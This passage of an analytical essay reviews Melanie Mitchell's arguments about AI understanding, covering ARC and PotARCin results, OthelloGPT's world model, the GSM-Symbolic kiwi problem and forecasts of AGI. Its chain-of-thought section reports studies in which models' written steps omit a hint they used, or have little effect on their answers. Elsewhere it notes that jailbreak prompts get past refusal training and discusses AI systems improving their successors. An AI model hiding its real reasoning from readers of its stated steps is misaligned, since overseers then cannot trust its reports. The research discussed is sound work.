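| Claude Sonnet 4, digits | 55.0% | 58% |
| o3, pictures | 29.2% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, pictures | 5.8% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, pictures | 6.9% | 14% |

With pictures, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Gemini got only 5.8% of the grids right but could explain nearly a quarter of the puzzles. The team found signs of misreading in 49% of o3's answers to pictures, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, put an object slightly out of place or confused the colours. Since a grid with one wrong cell counts as wrong, a model can understand the rule and still fail.

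This result strengthens the case against the group's 2023 verdict on GPT-4V, because that model had also misread the grids. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, argue more generally that tests of this kind need to separate perception from reasoning. A neural network can solve many of the puzzles as pictures. Hu (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, reports 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 from an image-processing network trained only on ARC puzzles. A program can therefore score this high on ARC without having learned anything else about the world.

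When the grids were given as digits, accuracy overstated competence for o3 and Gemini but not for Claude, which gave the intended rule slightly more often than the right grid. Some of Claude's grids were wrong only in format, and accepting them would raise its accuracy to 59%, about the same as the rate at which it gave the intended rule. o3's accuracy was 20 points higher than Claude's, but it didn't find the intended rule any more often. Its lead came from tasks where it got the right grid with a different rule, or where Claude gave the intended rule but the wrong grid.

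The incorrect grids were often large. Clean-up tasks require the solver to remove stray cells from a picture and reproduce everything else, and people got 89% of these right, compared with 47% for o3. The answer to a counting task is usually just a short row or column, and o3 scored 80% on these tasks while people scored 61%.

### How reliable are the labels?

Deciding whether a rule captures an idea takes judgement. To check theirs, Beger and colleagues had four annotators separately label 192 rules, 48 from each model and 48 from people. Any two of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average. Some of that would happen by luck, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa,

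*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Their average was 0.70, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 49%. Occasional disagreements on this scale are unlikely to create a gap of 20 points between o3 and people.

A bias that all the annotators shared could distort the models' figures for unintended rules, and measuring the annotators' agreement would not reveal it. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to turn a magenta cell black if it touched a black area connected to the border of the grid. The team counts this as a substitute for the idea of containment. But an area is outside a closed shape exactly when a path can run from it to the edge of the page without crossing the shape, so Gemini's rule is arguably an exact statement of what "outside" means. If the team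 tended to mark rules down for sounding like computer programs, the figures are too high.

A model's stated rule may not reflect how it produced the grid. With digits, the rule matched the model's own grid, right or wrong, in 98% of o3's answers, 92% of Claude's and 94.5% of Gemini's. Mitchell takes this as evidence that the rules are faithful. It is some evidence, but a model that found the grid first and then made up a rule to fit it would also score well. She calls stated rules "only a first approximation" to an explanation of how a model or a person reached an answer.

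The models didn't always give the same kind of rule for the same task. When the team ran 48 of the tasks three times, each model's overall percentages were stable, but only 54% to 56% of tasks got the same label every time. Claude's rule about the pile of shapes therefore comes from one run, and Claude might have mentioned the pile in another. Across its runs with digits, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 412 of the 480 tasks, or 86%. This suggests that o3 had most of the concepts available but didn't use them reliably, which is a milder failing than lacking them.

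Beger and colleagues did not repeat the study on newer models, but they ran a small experiment on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 using the public evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a punctuation mark, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, accuracy fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%.

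The symbols are supposed to be arbitrary, so the researchers concluded that training on ARC puzzles had made GPT-5.2 too dependent on the digits. Another possibility is that the model may read punctuation less accurately in any puzzle. Asking it to copy or describe the altered grids would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Whose rule is the right one?

Stephen Downes (2025), who writes about learning and technology, objected to the idea of an intended rule. He solved the puzzles in the study but did not find them obvious. In his view "the sample under-determines the rule", meaning that a few examples always fit many rules, so the solver has to guess which one the author had in mind. He also doubted that people abstract and reason this way.

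He is right that logic alone can't choose between two rules that both fit the demonstrations. A solver can reason well and still arrive at an "unintended" rule, because the word describes how closely its guess matches a person's. Beger and colleagues partly accept this. They say that non-humanlike reasoning can be desirable, as in AlphaFold, but they want models to share people's abstractions so that people can follow the models' explanations and predict how they will handle a new case.

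In the study, o3 produced the correct grid far more often when it stated the intended rule. Given the grids as digits and allowed to use Python, it stated the intended rule for 275 tasks and got 264 of them right, or 96%. It stated an unintended rule for 137 tasks and got 76 right, or 55%. Part of this difference is to be expected, because the designers' rule determines which grid is correct, and harder puzzles may also produce more unintended rules. Even so, a user would be wrong to trust all of o3's rules equally just because they fit every example.

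### PotARCin

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) reduces the reliance on human judgement by testing whether a model can use a rule in several ways. The name combines ARC with "Potemkin understanding". Marina Mancoridis and colleagues introduced that phrase in 2025 to describe cases where a model answers the usual questions about a concept but fails related ones that someone who understood it would be expected to get right.

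In the puzzle where a green shape moves one cell to the right, for example, a model would see the demonstrations and have to do five things, each in a separate conversation:

- **Definition:** write a Python program that applies the rule to any suitable grid.
- **Classification:** decide which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule, with no mistakes.
- **Constrained generation:** make up a new pair that follows it.
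- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks it, without changing too much.
- **Inversion:** work back from a final grid to a possible starting grid.

Programs do the marking. Each puzzle has a generator, which produces new pairs of grids, and a verifier, which turns any starting grid into the correct final one. The incorrect pairs include grids with recoloured cells, the output of deliberately damaged verifiers, and mistakes that people made on the same puzzles.

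The generators support Downes's complaint. In one ARC puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid has a single grey cell, and its position determines the row's new colour. One programmer's generator made only three-by-three grids, while another's allowed wider grids and divided each row into three regions. Both fit the demonstrations but implement different rules. Beger and colleagues chose the narrower kind of generator because a solver would have little reason to guess the broader rule. They warn that a pair marked invalid may still fit some other reasonable rule.

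They tested five models on the 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and on P-ARC, a set of 50 new puzzles they had made by hand.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1, usual test | ARC-AGI-1, all five | P-ARC, usual test | P-ARC, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
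| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

Gemini and Claude had almost the same usual score, but Gemini passed all five tests on far more of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Kimi had the lowest usual score, yet it passed all five tests on as many puzzles as Claude did.

The drop from one column to the next is less informative, because passing five tests is harder than passing one, even for a solver that understands the rule but sometimes makes mistakes. A model that passes each test 85% of the time, independently, will pass all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). All five models did better than this calculation would predict from their scores on the individual tests, because they tended to pass or fail the same puzzles on every test.

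Beger and colleagues tried to separate slips from real gaps by choosing 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests. When it took the five tests again, it failed at least one in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when it took a single kind of test five times. Using different tests found more failures, but most of them look like ordinary inconsistency. Without the constrained generation test, whose results differed from the rest, the two figures were 15.0% and 14.4%.

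The paper's claim that models "frequently contradict" rules they have stated correctly is also strongly worded, though the inconsistencies are real. Its main evidence is that when a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another test, the program agreed with that answer only 21% of the time. But a correct program can hardly agree with a wrong answer, so a better measure is how often models gave wrong answers after writing a correct program. On ARC-AGI-1, such models misjudged about 7% of the pairs in the classification test, and failed at inversion about 10% of the time and at constrained generation about 16%. They could not see their program while they answered.

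The very low scores on P-ARC are hard to interpret without a human comparison. The team kept a puzzle if at least one colleague who hadn't written it could solve it, and gave most puzzles to two or three colleagues. Nobody measured how many people could solve the puzzles or gave people the five tests. The definition test, which was the hardest for every model on P-ARC, requires a Python program, and many people who understand a rule could not write one. People might also have trouble with the classification test, where the models' most common error on P-ARC was to accept other people's mistakes as correct.

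The low scores may partly reflect how little the models reasoned. Beger and colleagues generally used low reasoning settings to limit the cost, although they gave Claude a large thinking budget. When they switched Claude's thinking off, its score on all five ARC-AGI-1 tests fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. They did not test higher settings or the later models with near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-1.

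## World models and step-by-step reasoning

PotARCin and similar tests evaluate a model by its answers. Mitchell has also asked whether LLMs build an internal model of the world that their text describes, and whether the steps that reasoning models write out are how they actually reach their answers.

### Sutskever's argument from prediction

Ilya Sutskever argued in 2023 that text is "a projection of the world", because people write about things that exist and happen. A network that predicts text well enough must therefore learn something about the world the text describes. Suppose a woman in a story leaves ice cream in her car all afternoon, and the network has to predict what she finds. A network that has only learned that "melted" often follows "ice cream" will be wrong if the story is set in Norway in January, while one that keeps track of the temperature will be right in both summer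 and winter. Since training rewards every gain in accuracy, it should push the network towards keeping track of the temperature. Sutskever concluded that the network learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world.

Training rewards correct predictions no matter how the network reaches them, so the network may rely on shortcuts, as BERT did. Mitchell gives the example of a network that learned to classify skin lesions as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors had more often put rulers beside malignant lesions.

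In *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, Mitchell (2023) called Sutskever's claim "a provocative hypothesis" and asked what evidence supported it. She began the column with a Tesla that kept braking at the same spot, where a billboard showed a sheriff holding up a stop sign. The car had recognised the sign, but a driver with a model of the world knows that a picture of a stop sign doesn't control traffic.

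She returned to the subject in February 2025 with a two-part newsletter post. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she noted that researchers don't agree on what a world model is, and borrowed a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can answer. A look-up table can give only the answers stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the earth's orbit would change if the sun were 5% heavier.

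Mitchell thought that the associations LLMs learn between words were like maps, and that their ability to follow who is doing what in a story was more like an orrery. She knew of little evidence that LLMs have anything like a simulator. Even their ability to follow a story may be unreliable. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she said that chatbots can write a coherent short story but often fail in strange ways when asked about it, though she gave no figures and named no models.

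### What the Othello network learned

The most widely cited evidence for Sutskever's side comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc has to trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A list of moves such as E3, D3, C5 doesn't directly give the colour of the disc on any square, because later moves may have flipped it.

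Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small network called OthelloGPT on 20 million sequences of random legal Othello moves. The network saw only the names of the moves, never a board or the rules, and learned to predict a legal next move. According to The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, its share of illegal moves fell from 93.29% before training to 0.01% after. It also did well on sequences it had not seen.

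Li and colleagues tested whether OthelloGPT kept track of the board by training probes, small programs that use the network's internal activity to predict whether a particular square is black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only multiply each number in that activity by a fixed weight and add up the results, did badly. Probes that were themselves small neural networks were right about 98% of the time.

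Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* why this did not impress her at first. The moves determine the board, so even if OthelloGPT had stored only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could have worked out the board from them itself.

Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, changed Mitchell's mind by testing for ownership instead of colour. He and his collaborators trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", depending on who had just moved, and the probes were right 99.5% of the time. OthelloGPT had encoded who owned each disc rather than its colour. A linear probe takes a fixed weighted sum of the network's activity, so it could not read colour when the same activity meant black after one player's move and white after the other's.

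The network might still have represented the board without using that information to predict moves, so both teams altered the activity that encoded the board. OthelloGPT's predicted moves changed to fit the altered position. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove Nanda's claims and failed.

In the *Science* column, she called the Othello work "a fascinating proof of principle" but saw "a chasm" between it and Sutskever's claim about the real world. A person's model of Othello would also include the rules and strategy, and would help them adapt to new versions of the game and explain their decisions. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* adds that people can play a full game of Othello with pen and paper but can't sweep a floor that way.

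Both objections are fair if someone uses the Othello study to show that ChatGPT understands the world. The study impressed Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain team, who wrote in *Does AI understand the world* that he and Geoffrey Hinton agreed that LLMs understand the world. But the experiment does refute a stronger sceptical claim, that a network trained only to predict symbols can learn nothing except which symbols go together, because OthelloGPT learned about a board that none of its training data showed.

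### A model of the board or a bag of rules

In July 2024 a group of students on a training programme with Nanda looked more closely at how OthelloGPT works out the board. They reported in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024) that the model seems to use many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One unit in the network represents the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are now "yours". Another represents the rule that if B4 does not come before A4 in the list of moves, B4 is empty. The second rule is sometimes wrong, since someone may have played B4 after A4. Some of the rules contradict each other, but together they nearly always give the right board.

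Mitchell compared this to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions without a simple underlying law. She wrote that if the students were right, OthelloGPT's model of the game was neither efficient nor abstract and could not easily adapt to a 10-by-10 board.

The students' finding is compatible with Nanda's. He showed that OthelloGPT has a record of the board and uses it, and they showed that it probably calculates this record in a messy way, though they could not rule out that it had also learned a single short method. The ten-by-ten board is a poor test because OthelloGPT has names for only 64 squares and could not output a move on the other 36. A fairer test would keep the same squares and change a rule.

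Mitchell thinks people probably use a mixture of abstract models and rules of thumb too. She guesses that they form abstract models because their memory, speed and energy are limited, and suggests that machines might need similar limits. If so, larger networks would be under less pressure to find general rules, which is roughly the opposite of what Sutskever expects. The experiments on grokking are evidence against her guess, since networks that had room to memorise their examples still later replaced what they had memorised with a short rule.

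In February 2025 Mitchell concluded that there was not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in LLMs. Quanta Magazine went further that September, reporting that today's generative AI systems appear to learn "bags of heuristics" instead of world models. The students' evidence can't support a claim that broad, because it comes from one small network trained on one game. Mitchell had been more careful, writing that LLMs' failures were "possibly" due to a similar reliance on heuristics. Beckmann and Queloz compare the sceptical view to "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, which seems intelligent because it has memorised a massive table of replies. They argue that recent findings about networks' internal mechanisms don't fit that picture.

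By 2026 Mitchell was relying more on behaviour as evidence. She wrote in The Yale Review that the models' bizarre errors show that their world models, if they have any, "are not like ours". That inference is reasonable, but other behaviour is evidence against it. GPT-6 Astra has worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, written them down and used them to plan, which is much of what the 2023 column said a humanlike model of Othello would make possible.

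### Ciphers and chains of thought

In her October 2024 post *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up*, Mitchell uses "reasoning" as an umbrella term for deduction, analogy, common sense and other systematic ways of solving problems. She thinks reasoning usually has to generalize beyond particular examples, and the post covers three studies of whether LLMs' reasoning does.

Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reverse the order of the words in a sequence. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was a likely piece of text, such as a normal sentence, and 53% of the time when the answer was an unlikely one. The procedure is the same in both cases, so a system that followed it would do equally well on both.

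Another study, by Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and McCoy, used shift ciphers to test what a chain of thought adds. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of two, "jazz" becomes "lcbb". Without a chain of thought, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 got almost nothing right at most shifts. When the prompt included an example with the steps written out, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 32%.

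The pattern of errors gives some idea of how the models did the task. A program that followed the rule exactly would be right at every shift. A solver that followed the rule but sometimes made mistakes would do worse on larger shifts, because they take more steps. If it has a 1% chance of making a mistake each time it moves one letter by one place, it will get a seven-letter word right 93% of the time with a shift of one (0.99⁷), but only 43% of the time with a shift of twelve (0.99⁸⁴). A shift of 25 is easy, because it is the same as moving back one place. A solver that relied on memory would do best on a shift of 13, which people on the internet often use to hide spoilers.

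Claude 3's accuracy was high for small and large shifts and low for most in between, with a peak at 13. The models were also more accurate when the answer was text that was likely to occur. The study therefore found evidence of memory, guessing based on probability, and error-prone reasoning. People would probably show some of the same pattern, since they also make more mistakes on long calculations and remember answers they have seen many times. Mitchell found the results intriguing but pointed out that they came from a single task.

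### Oliver's kiwis

The third study, from Apple, got the most attention. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 primary-school word problems from GSM-8K and replaced the names and numbers with blanks. They filled in the blanks in different ways to make 50 versions of each problem, then compared 25 models' scores on the new versions and the originals.

Most of the models did worse on the new versions, although GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Contamination is one plausible explanation, since GSM-8K had been public for years. Another is that the 100 originals happened to be slightly easier, which would have helped every model.

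Mirzadeh and colleagues also made much of how scores varied from one set of 100 problems to another. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for one of Google's Gemma models and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. They did not expect such variation from a pupil who understood the mathematics. But chance alone could produce it. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each problem right, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of

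√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points,

and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. A pupil who averaged 80% because of careless slips would vary by a similar amount.

Their last experiment is harder to explain away. They added a remark to each problem that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The problem asks how many kiwis he has. Small kiwis are still kiwis, so the answer is

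44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five smaller kiwis from Sunday's total, leaving 83, and answered 185. Meta's much smaller Llama3-8B made the same mistake. Adding remarks like the one about the smaller kiwis lowered accuracy by more than 65 points for Phi-3-mini, the worst case, and significantly for o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time. Including eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark in the prompt didn't restore accuracy for most models, though it helped some a good deal.

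Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple concluded that LLMs' reasoning may be closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to real logical reasoning. Mitchell reported that some people thought this too strong and suspected that better prompts would let the same models solve all the problems. She answered that many people had taken the models' original scores as proof of reasoning without asking for tests of robustness. Others asked whether the irrelevant remarks added to the problems would also mislead humans. Mitchell regretted that the team had not tested this. She guessed that the remarks would mislead many people, but that people could overcome this by thinking carefully.

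A comparison with people matters here because school problems rarely include useless numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves suggest that the models had trained on problems containing only the information needed. A child who has learned from such problems may also assume that the five is there for a reason. *The rise of reasoning machines* objects more generally that showing individual failures "cannot be a proof of absence". The kiwi results show that the models' reasoning was unreliable in 2024, which is a serious fault in a tool, but they do not show that the models could not reason.

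### Inside a misled model

Two years later, Qu and Gomes traced this mistake inside Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer network, in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026). In one of their problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to work out her daily income. Qu and Gomes found that Llama goes through four stages, each ending at a particular layer.

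| Stage | What the network has by the end | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | A quantity produced, two used up, the rest sold | 22 |
| Planning | (*x* − *y* − *z*) × *u* | 36 |
| Filling in the numbers | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | 40 |
| Calculation | 18 | 80 |

Just before Llama answered, probes could detect names and objects from the story, such as "Janet" and "ducks", with 78% accuracy in the early layers, but hardly better than chance from layer 22 on. They could first read the problem's numbers at layer 40, and the answer by the end. No probe could read the plan directly, because the same plan can take many equivalent forms. Qu and Gomes located the plan by copying internal activity between pairs of problems that differed by one operation and checking at which layers this changed what Llama did.

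They then gave Llama problems with misleading remarks, and matching problems in which a neutral remark contained the same number. When the model got only the misleading version wrong, they copied its internal activity from the neutral version into the misleading one. Doing this before layer 22 corrected the answer, but by layer 36 it made almost no difference. The misleading remark had therefore corrupted the model's plan. In the kiwi problem, a model like this tracks the events and can do the arithmetic, but its plan includes a subtraction that doesn't belong.

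Qu and Gomes traced the planning to 297 attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another. When they switched off all 297, Llama solved only 2% of the problems it normally got right, compared with 98% when they switched off the same number of heads elsewhere. Among the 297 heads, 134 tended to counteract the misleading remark. Doubling the output of these 134 corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for a similar number of heads elsewhere.

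This is better evidence about how LLMs reason than the scores alone. Llama forms a plan without the story's details that could apply to eggs or kiwis, which is more abstract than "pattern matching" suggests. The plan also affects the answer, as Mitchell requires of a world model, but an irrelevant remark can easily disrupt it. The heads that fail on the misleading problems are the ones the model needs to solve the normal ones, so a wrong answer to the kiwi problem is weak evidence that a model has no general method.

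Other tests suggest that the weakness persisted beyond the models of 2024. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems in Bangla, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20% when the researchers added two irrelevant facts. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, directed far more attention to irrelevant text when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

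None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models have helped to prove famous theorems, which they would be unlikely to do if an irrelevant remark could easily mislead them. Qu and Gomes had Claude Opus 4.7 propose the misleading remarks, which would be hard to do without recognising what is irrelevant, although a person chose one of every three. The kiwi problem is no longer a useful test because so many people have published it with the answer.

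Mitchell used Apple's kiwi test again in June 2026, in The Yale Review, as an example of how "today's AI systems" fail. The test's results were from 2024, so they could not show how systems performed in 2026. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI made a similar complaint to Quanta Magazine about *The Illusion of Thinking*, a separate Apple paper from 2025, which had reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on some puzzles. He called those results wrong and blamed a quirk in how companies had trained the models, which he said was gone from GPT-5.5 onwards. He offered no new experiment but said it would be interesting to repeat the old ones.

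### Do the written steps show how a model reached its answer?

The probes revealed stages in Llama's solutions to problems it had to answer without showing its working. A network can therefore go through several stages of a solution without writing them down, which raises the question of what a reasoning model's written steps are for.

In her March 2025 *Science* column, *Artificial intelligence learns to reason*, Mitchell wrote that people solve problems in many ways, including memorised steps, rules of thumb, analogies and "sometimes even genuine deductive logic". But when people discussed reasoning models, she wrote, "reasoning" seemed to mean producing plausible steps in ordinary language. In *What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs*, she called the models' benchmark results "undeniably impressive" but thought their robustness was largely untested, especially on problems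 without clear answers.

The way companies train these models gives a reason for doubt. The method, which Ippolito and Zhang (2025) call reinforcement in *AI can learn to show its workings through trial and error*, favours chains that end in the correct answer. If a model writes ten solutions to the kiwi problem and seven end in 190, the simplest version of the method makes all seven more likely. It doesn't check whether the steps are true or whether the model used them. A chain with pointless steps, or with two errors that cancel out, gets the same reward as a sound one. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted this kind of training encourages models to write faithful chains.

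Experiments support his doubt. Anthropic found that a hint in the prompt can lead a model to a particular answer even though its written steps never mention the hint. Quanta Magazine describes several others:

- Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and it did no worse on a formal reasoning task.
- A model that the same laboratory trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid steps and still got the right answer.
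- Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought.
- A 2025 study of open-source reasoning models found that between 30% and 60% of their steps had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half the steps barely affected their scores.

Mitchell told the magazine that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of it isn't even useful. Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to jog one's memory. He thinks the written steps make the model more likely to retrieve something close to a solution from what it learned in training, and that their meaning may not matter. Bubeck said of OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem that "the model is reasoning like a human would".

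The experiments support Mitchell's summary better than they support Kambhampati's theory. If 30% to 60% of the steps have little effect, the rest may well have some, and people's rough notes also contain unnecessary material. The dots show that a model can benefit from extra computation without readable words, but that computation could still be reasoning. Long problems also differ from short ones because a network does a limited amount of work for each word it produces. In a long calculation it has to store intermediate results somewhere, and the text it has already written is an obvious place. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that this written memory lets networks solve problems they otherwise couldn't.

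The written steps are sometimes informative. o1-mini's steps included subtracting the five small kiwis, which explains its answer exactly. Similarly, Qu and Gomes found the heads involved in Llama by looking for the sentence where its written reasoning first used the misleading number. A user can treat the steps as a clue to an error, but shouldn't assume that convincing steps give the real reason for the answer.

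Outsiders can't check this for the models that matter most. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that anyone could read the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof, but OpenAI had released only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another of its models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their models' raw chains of thought private, and outside researchers can run experiments like Qu and Gomes's only on models whose weights are public. Mitchell hopes that mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, will eventually show what AI models can do and what mistakes they are likely to make. But she told Quanta in August 2026 that she didn't think anyone had yet worked out how to do it properly.

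## What Mitchell concludes about near-term AGI

Researchers can't yet determine a model's abilities from its internal workings, so forecasts of AGI have to rely on how models perform in tests and at work. Mitchell thinks this evidence is too poor to support the dates that company heads and some researchers confidently give. At times she has gone further and argued that AGI is not close, and that AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity.

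Mitchell's view that language models lack humanlike understanding does not imply that AGI is distant, or that a distant AGI would be safe. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that definition without having any of the concepts that she and Krakauer describe. Bengio told The Hub, a Canadian news site, in June 2023 that he would worry even if superhuman AI were twenty years away, because the world has taken decades to do very little about climate change.

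### Jagged intelligence

In her June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell describes current AI as "jagged intelligence", a recent term for abilities that are excellent on some problems and surprisingly poor on similar ones. A chatbot may summarise a real book accurately and then summarise a nonexistent one just as confidently. Developers train it at length to refuse dangerous requests, yet a cleverly worded prompt can get it to comply.

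With such a system, a tester has to check each ability separately. Mitchell applies this to comparisons between AI and human professionals. OpenAI reported that the best models were approaching the quality of industry experts' work on certain economically valuable tasks, and Altman called ChatGPT a better diagnostician than most doctors. She replies that such comparisons come from benchmarks rather than long trials in real workplaces.

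She also quotes Sutskever, who said in autumn 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His opinion matters because he helped build these systems and believes they learn a model of the world. But although jaggedness limits what anyone can infer from a high score, it doesn't limit how fast low scores can rise, as they did on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Mitchell writes that the puzzling failures "have not gone away as these systems have progressed", but her main example, the kiwi problem, dates from 2024.

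### Tasks and jobs

Mitchell also objects that forecasters draw conclusions about jobs from AI's performance on tasks such as classifying a medical image, writing code to a specification or drafting an advertisement for a house. Someone who does a job also has to see how such tasks affect one another and adapt when circumstances change. She quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that the tasks easiest to measure are the least typical of professional work. In their view, researchers who concentrate on benchmarks consistently overestimate AI's effect on the world.

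Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because neural networks would obviously do better than them within five years. Mitchell uses this as an example, writing ten years later that AI had not replaced any radiologists and that there was a dire shortage of them. Hinton's prediction was about one task, reading scans, but his advice was about the whole job. The shortage shows that his advice was bad, but not how well AI now reads scans.

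A job can also survive while most of the people who do it lose theirs. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work in a job, and the rest takes as long as before, each worker can produce

1 / (1 − *s*)

times as much. When *s* is 0.9, one person can do the work of ten, even though AI can't do the whole job. How many people employers then need depends on whether customers want ten times as much of the product. Mitchell's distinction is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI can replace a whole profession. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI will greatly reduce employment, which is what Altman predicts when he says that AI will replace 40% of jobs by 2030.

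### Forecasts that failed, and one nearly due

In her 2024 column, Mitchell recounts Simon's twenty-year forecast of 1965 and a bolder one that also failed. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of AI, as predicting a machine with an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

In 2018, Mitchell wrote in the *New York Times* that she had seen earlier forecasts of human-level AI fail during her decades in the field, and that she was certain the latest would fall short as well. A statistics blog quoted her in the title of a post, *Melanie Miller says, "As someone who has worked in A.I. for decades"* (2018), which gets her surname wrong.

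Past failures are a reason to distrust forecasters, but they don't justify certainty. Anything that takes a long time to arrive accumulates failed forecasts, and the record so far would look the same whether AGI is two years away or two hundred. Sceptics have misjudged machines too. Mitchell notes that some scholars thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess, translate or hold a conversation. She concludes that human-level intelligence keeps turning out to be more complex than researchers expect. People are also bad at guessing which abilities machines will acquire next. LeCun told The Hub in 2023 that he bet today's kind of LLM would disappear within five years. Eighteen months before his deadline, the leading chatbots still run on LLMs.

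The most recent forecast that Mitchell doubts came in January 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that models might be six to twelve months away from "doing all of what software engineers do end-to-end". By early December, with the deadline close, this had not happened, although AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Cognition's benchmark "FrontierCode 2.0" (October 2026) grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Anthropic reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026) that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on it, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

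A model that fails half of such tests can't do an engineer's whole job unaided. The score doesn't show how much it still has to improve, because maintainers also reject changes that people write. Amodei will probably miss his date. But if models can do the whole job within two years of it, he will have been much closer than anyone who expected it to take decades.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

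Mitchell's 2024 column makes a more theoretical argument. AI researchers often define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals, or to maximise a reward, in many environments. Some infer that a machine with human-level intelligence would apply this ability to its own software and repeatedly make itself more intelligent. One extreme prediction is that it would become thousands or millions of times more intelligent than people.

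According to Mitchell, most cognitive scientists would agree that intelligence is a mixture of general and specialised abilities, mostly adapted to a particular way of life, rather than a quantity on one scale that an engineer could turn up. They would also agree that it depends on having a body and emotions, and on learning from other people. Mitchell doubts that an intelligent system would have easy access to its own "software", since people can't rewire their brains to make themselves smarter. People have become more capable as a group, but through computers, schools and libraries.

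The comparison with the brain is the weak point, because engineers can copy, measure and alter every weight in a neural network, while a person can't adjust the connections in her own brain. An AI system that could do those engineers' work could improve its successor without any special insight into itself. This doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity, since the system would only have to be very good at AI research, even if it were bad at other things.

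Mitchell's conclusion is more cautious than the rest of the column. She compares a science of superintelligent machines to astrobiology, which must predict what life on other planets might be like without having observed any. She thinks only a long investigation of general principles can settle what AGI means and what it would do.

### Proofs that nobody had written before

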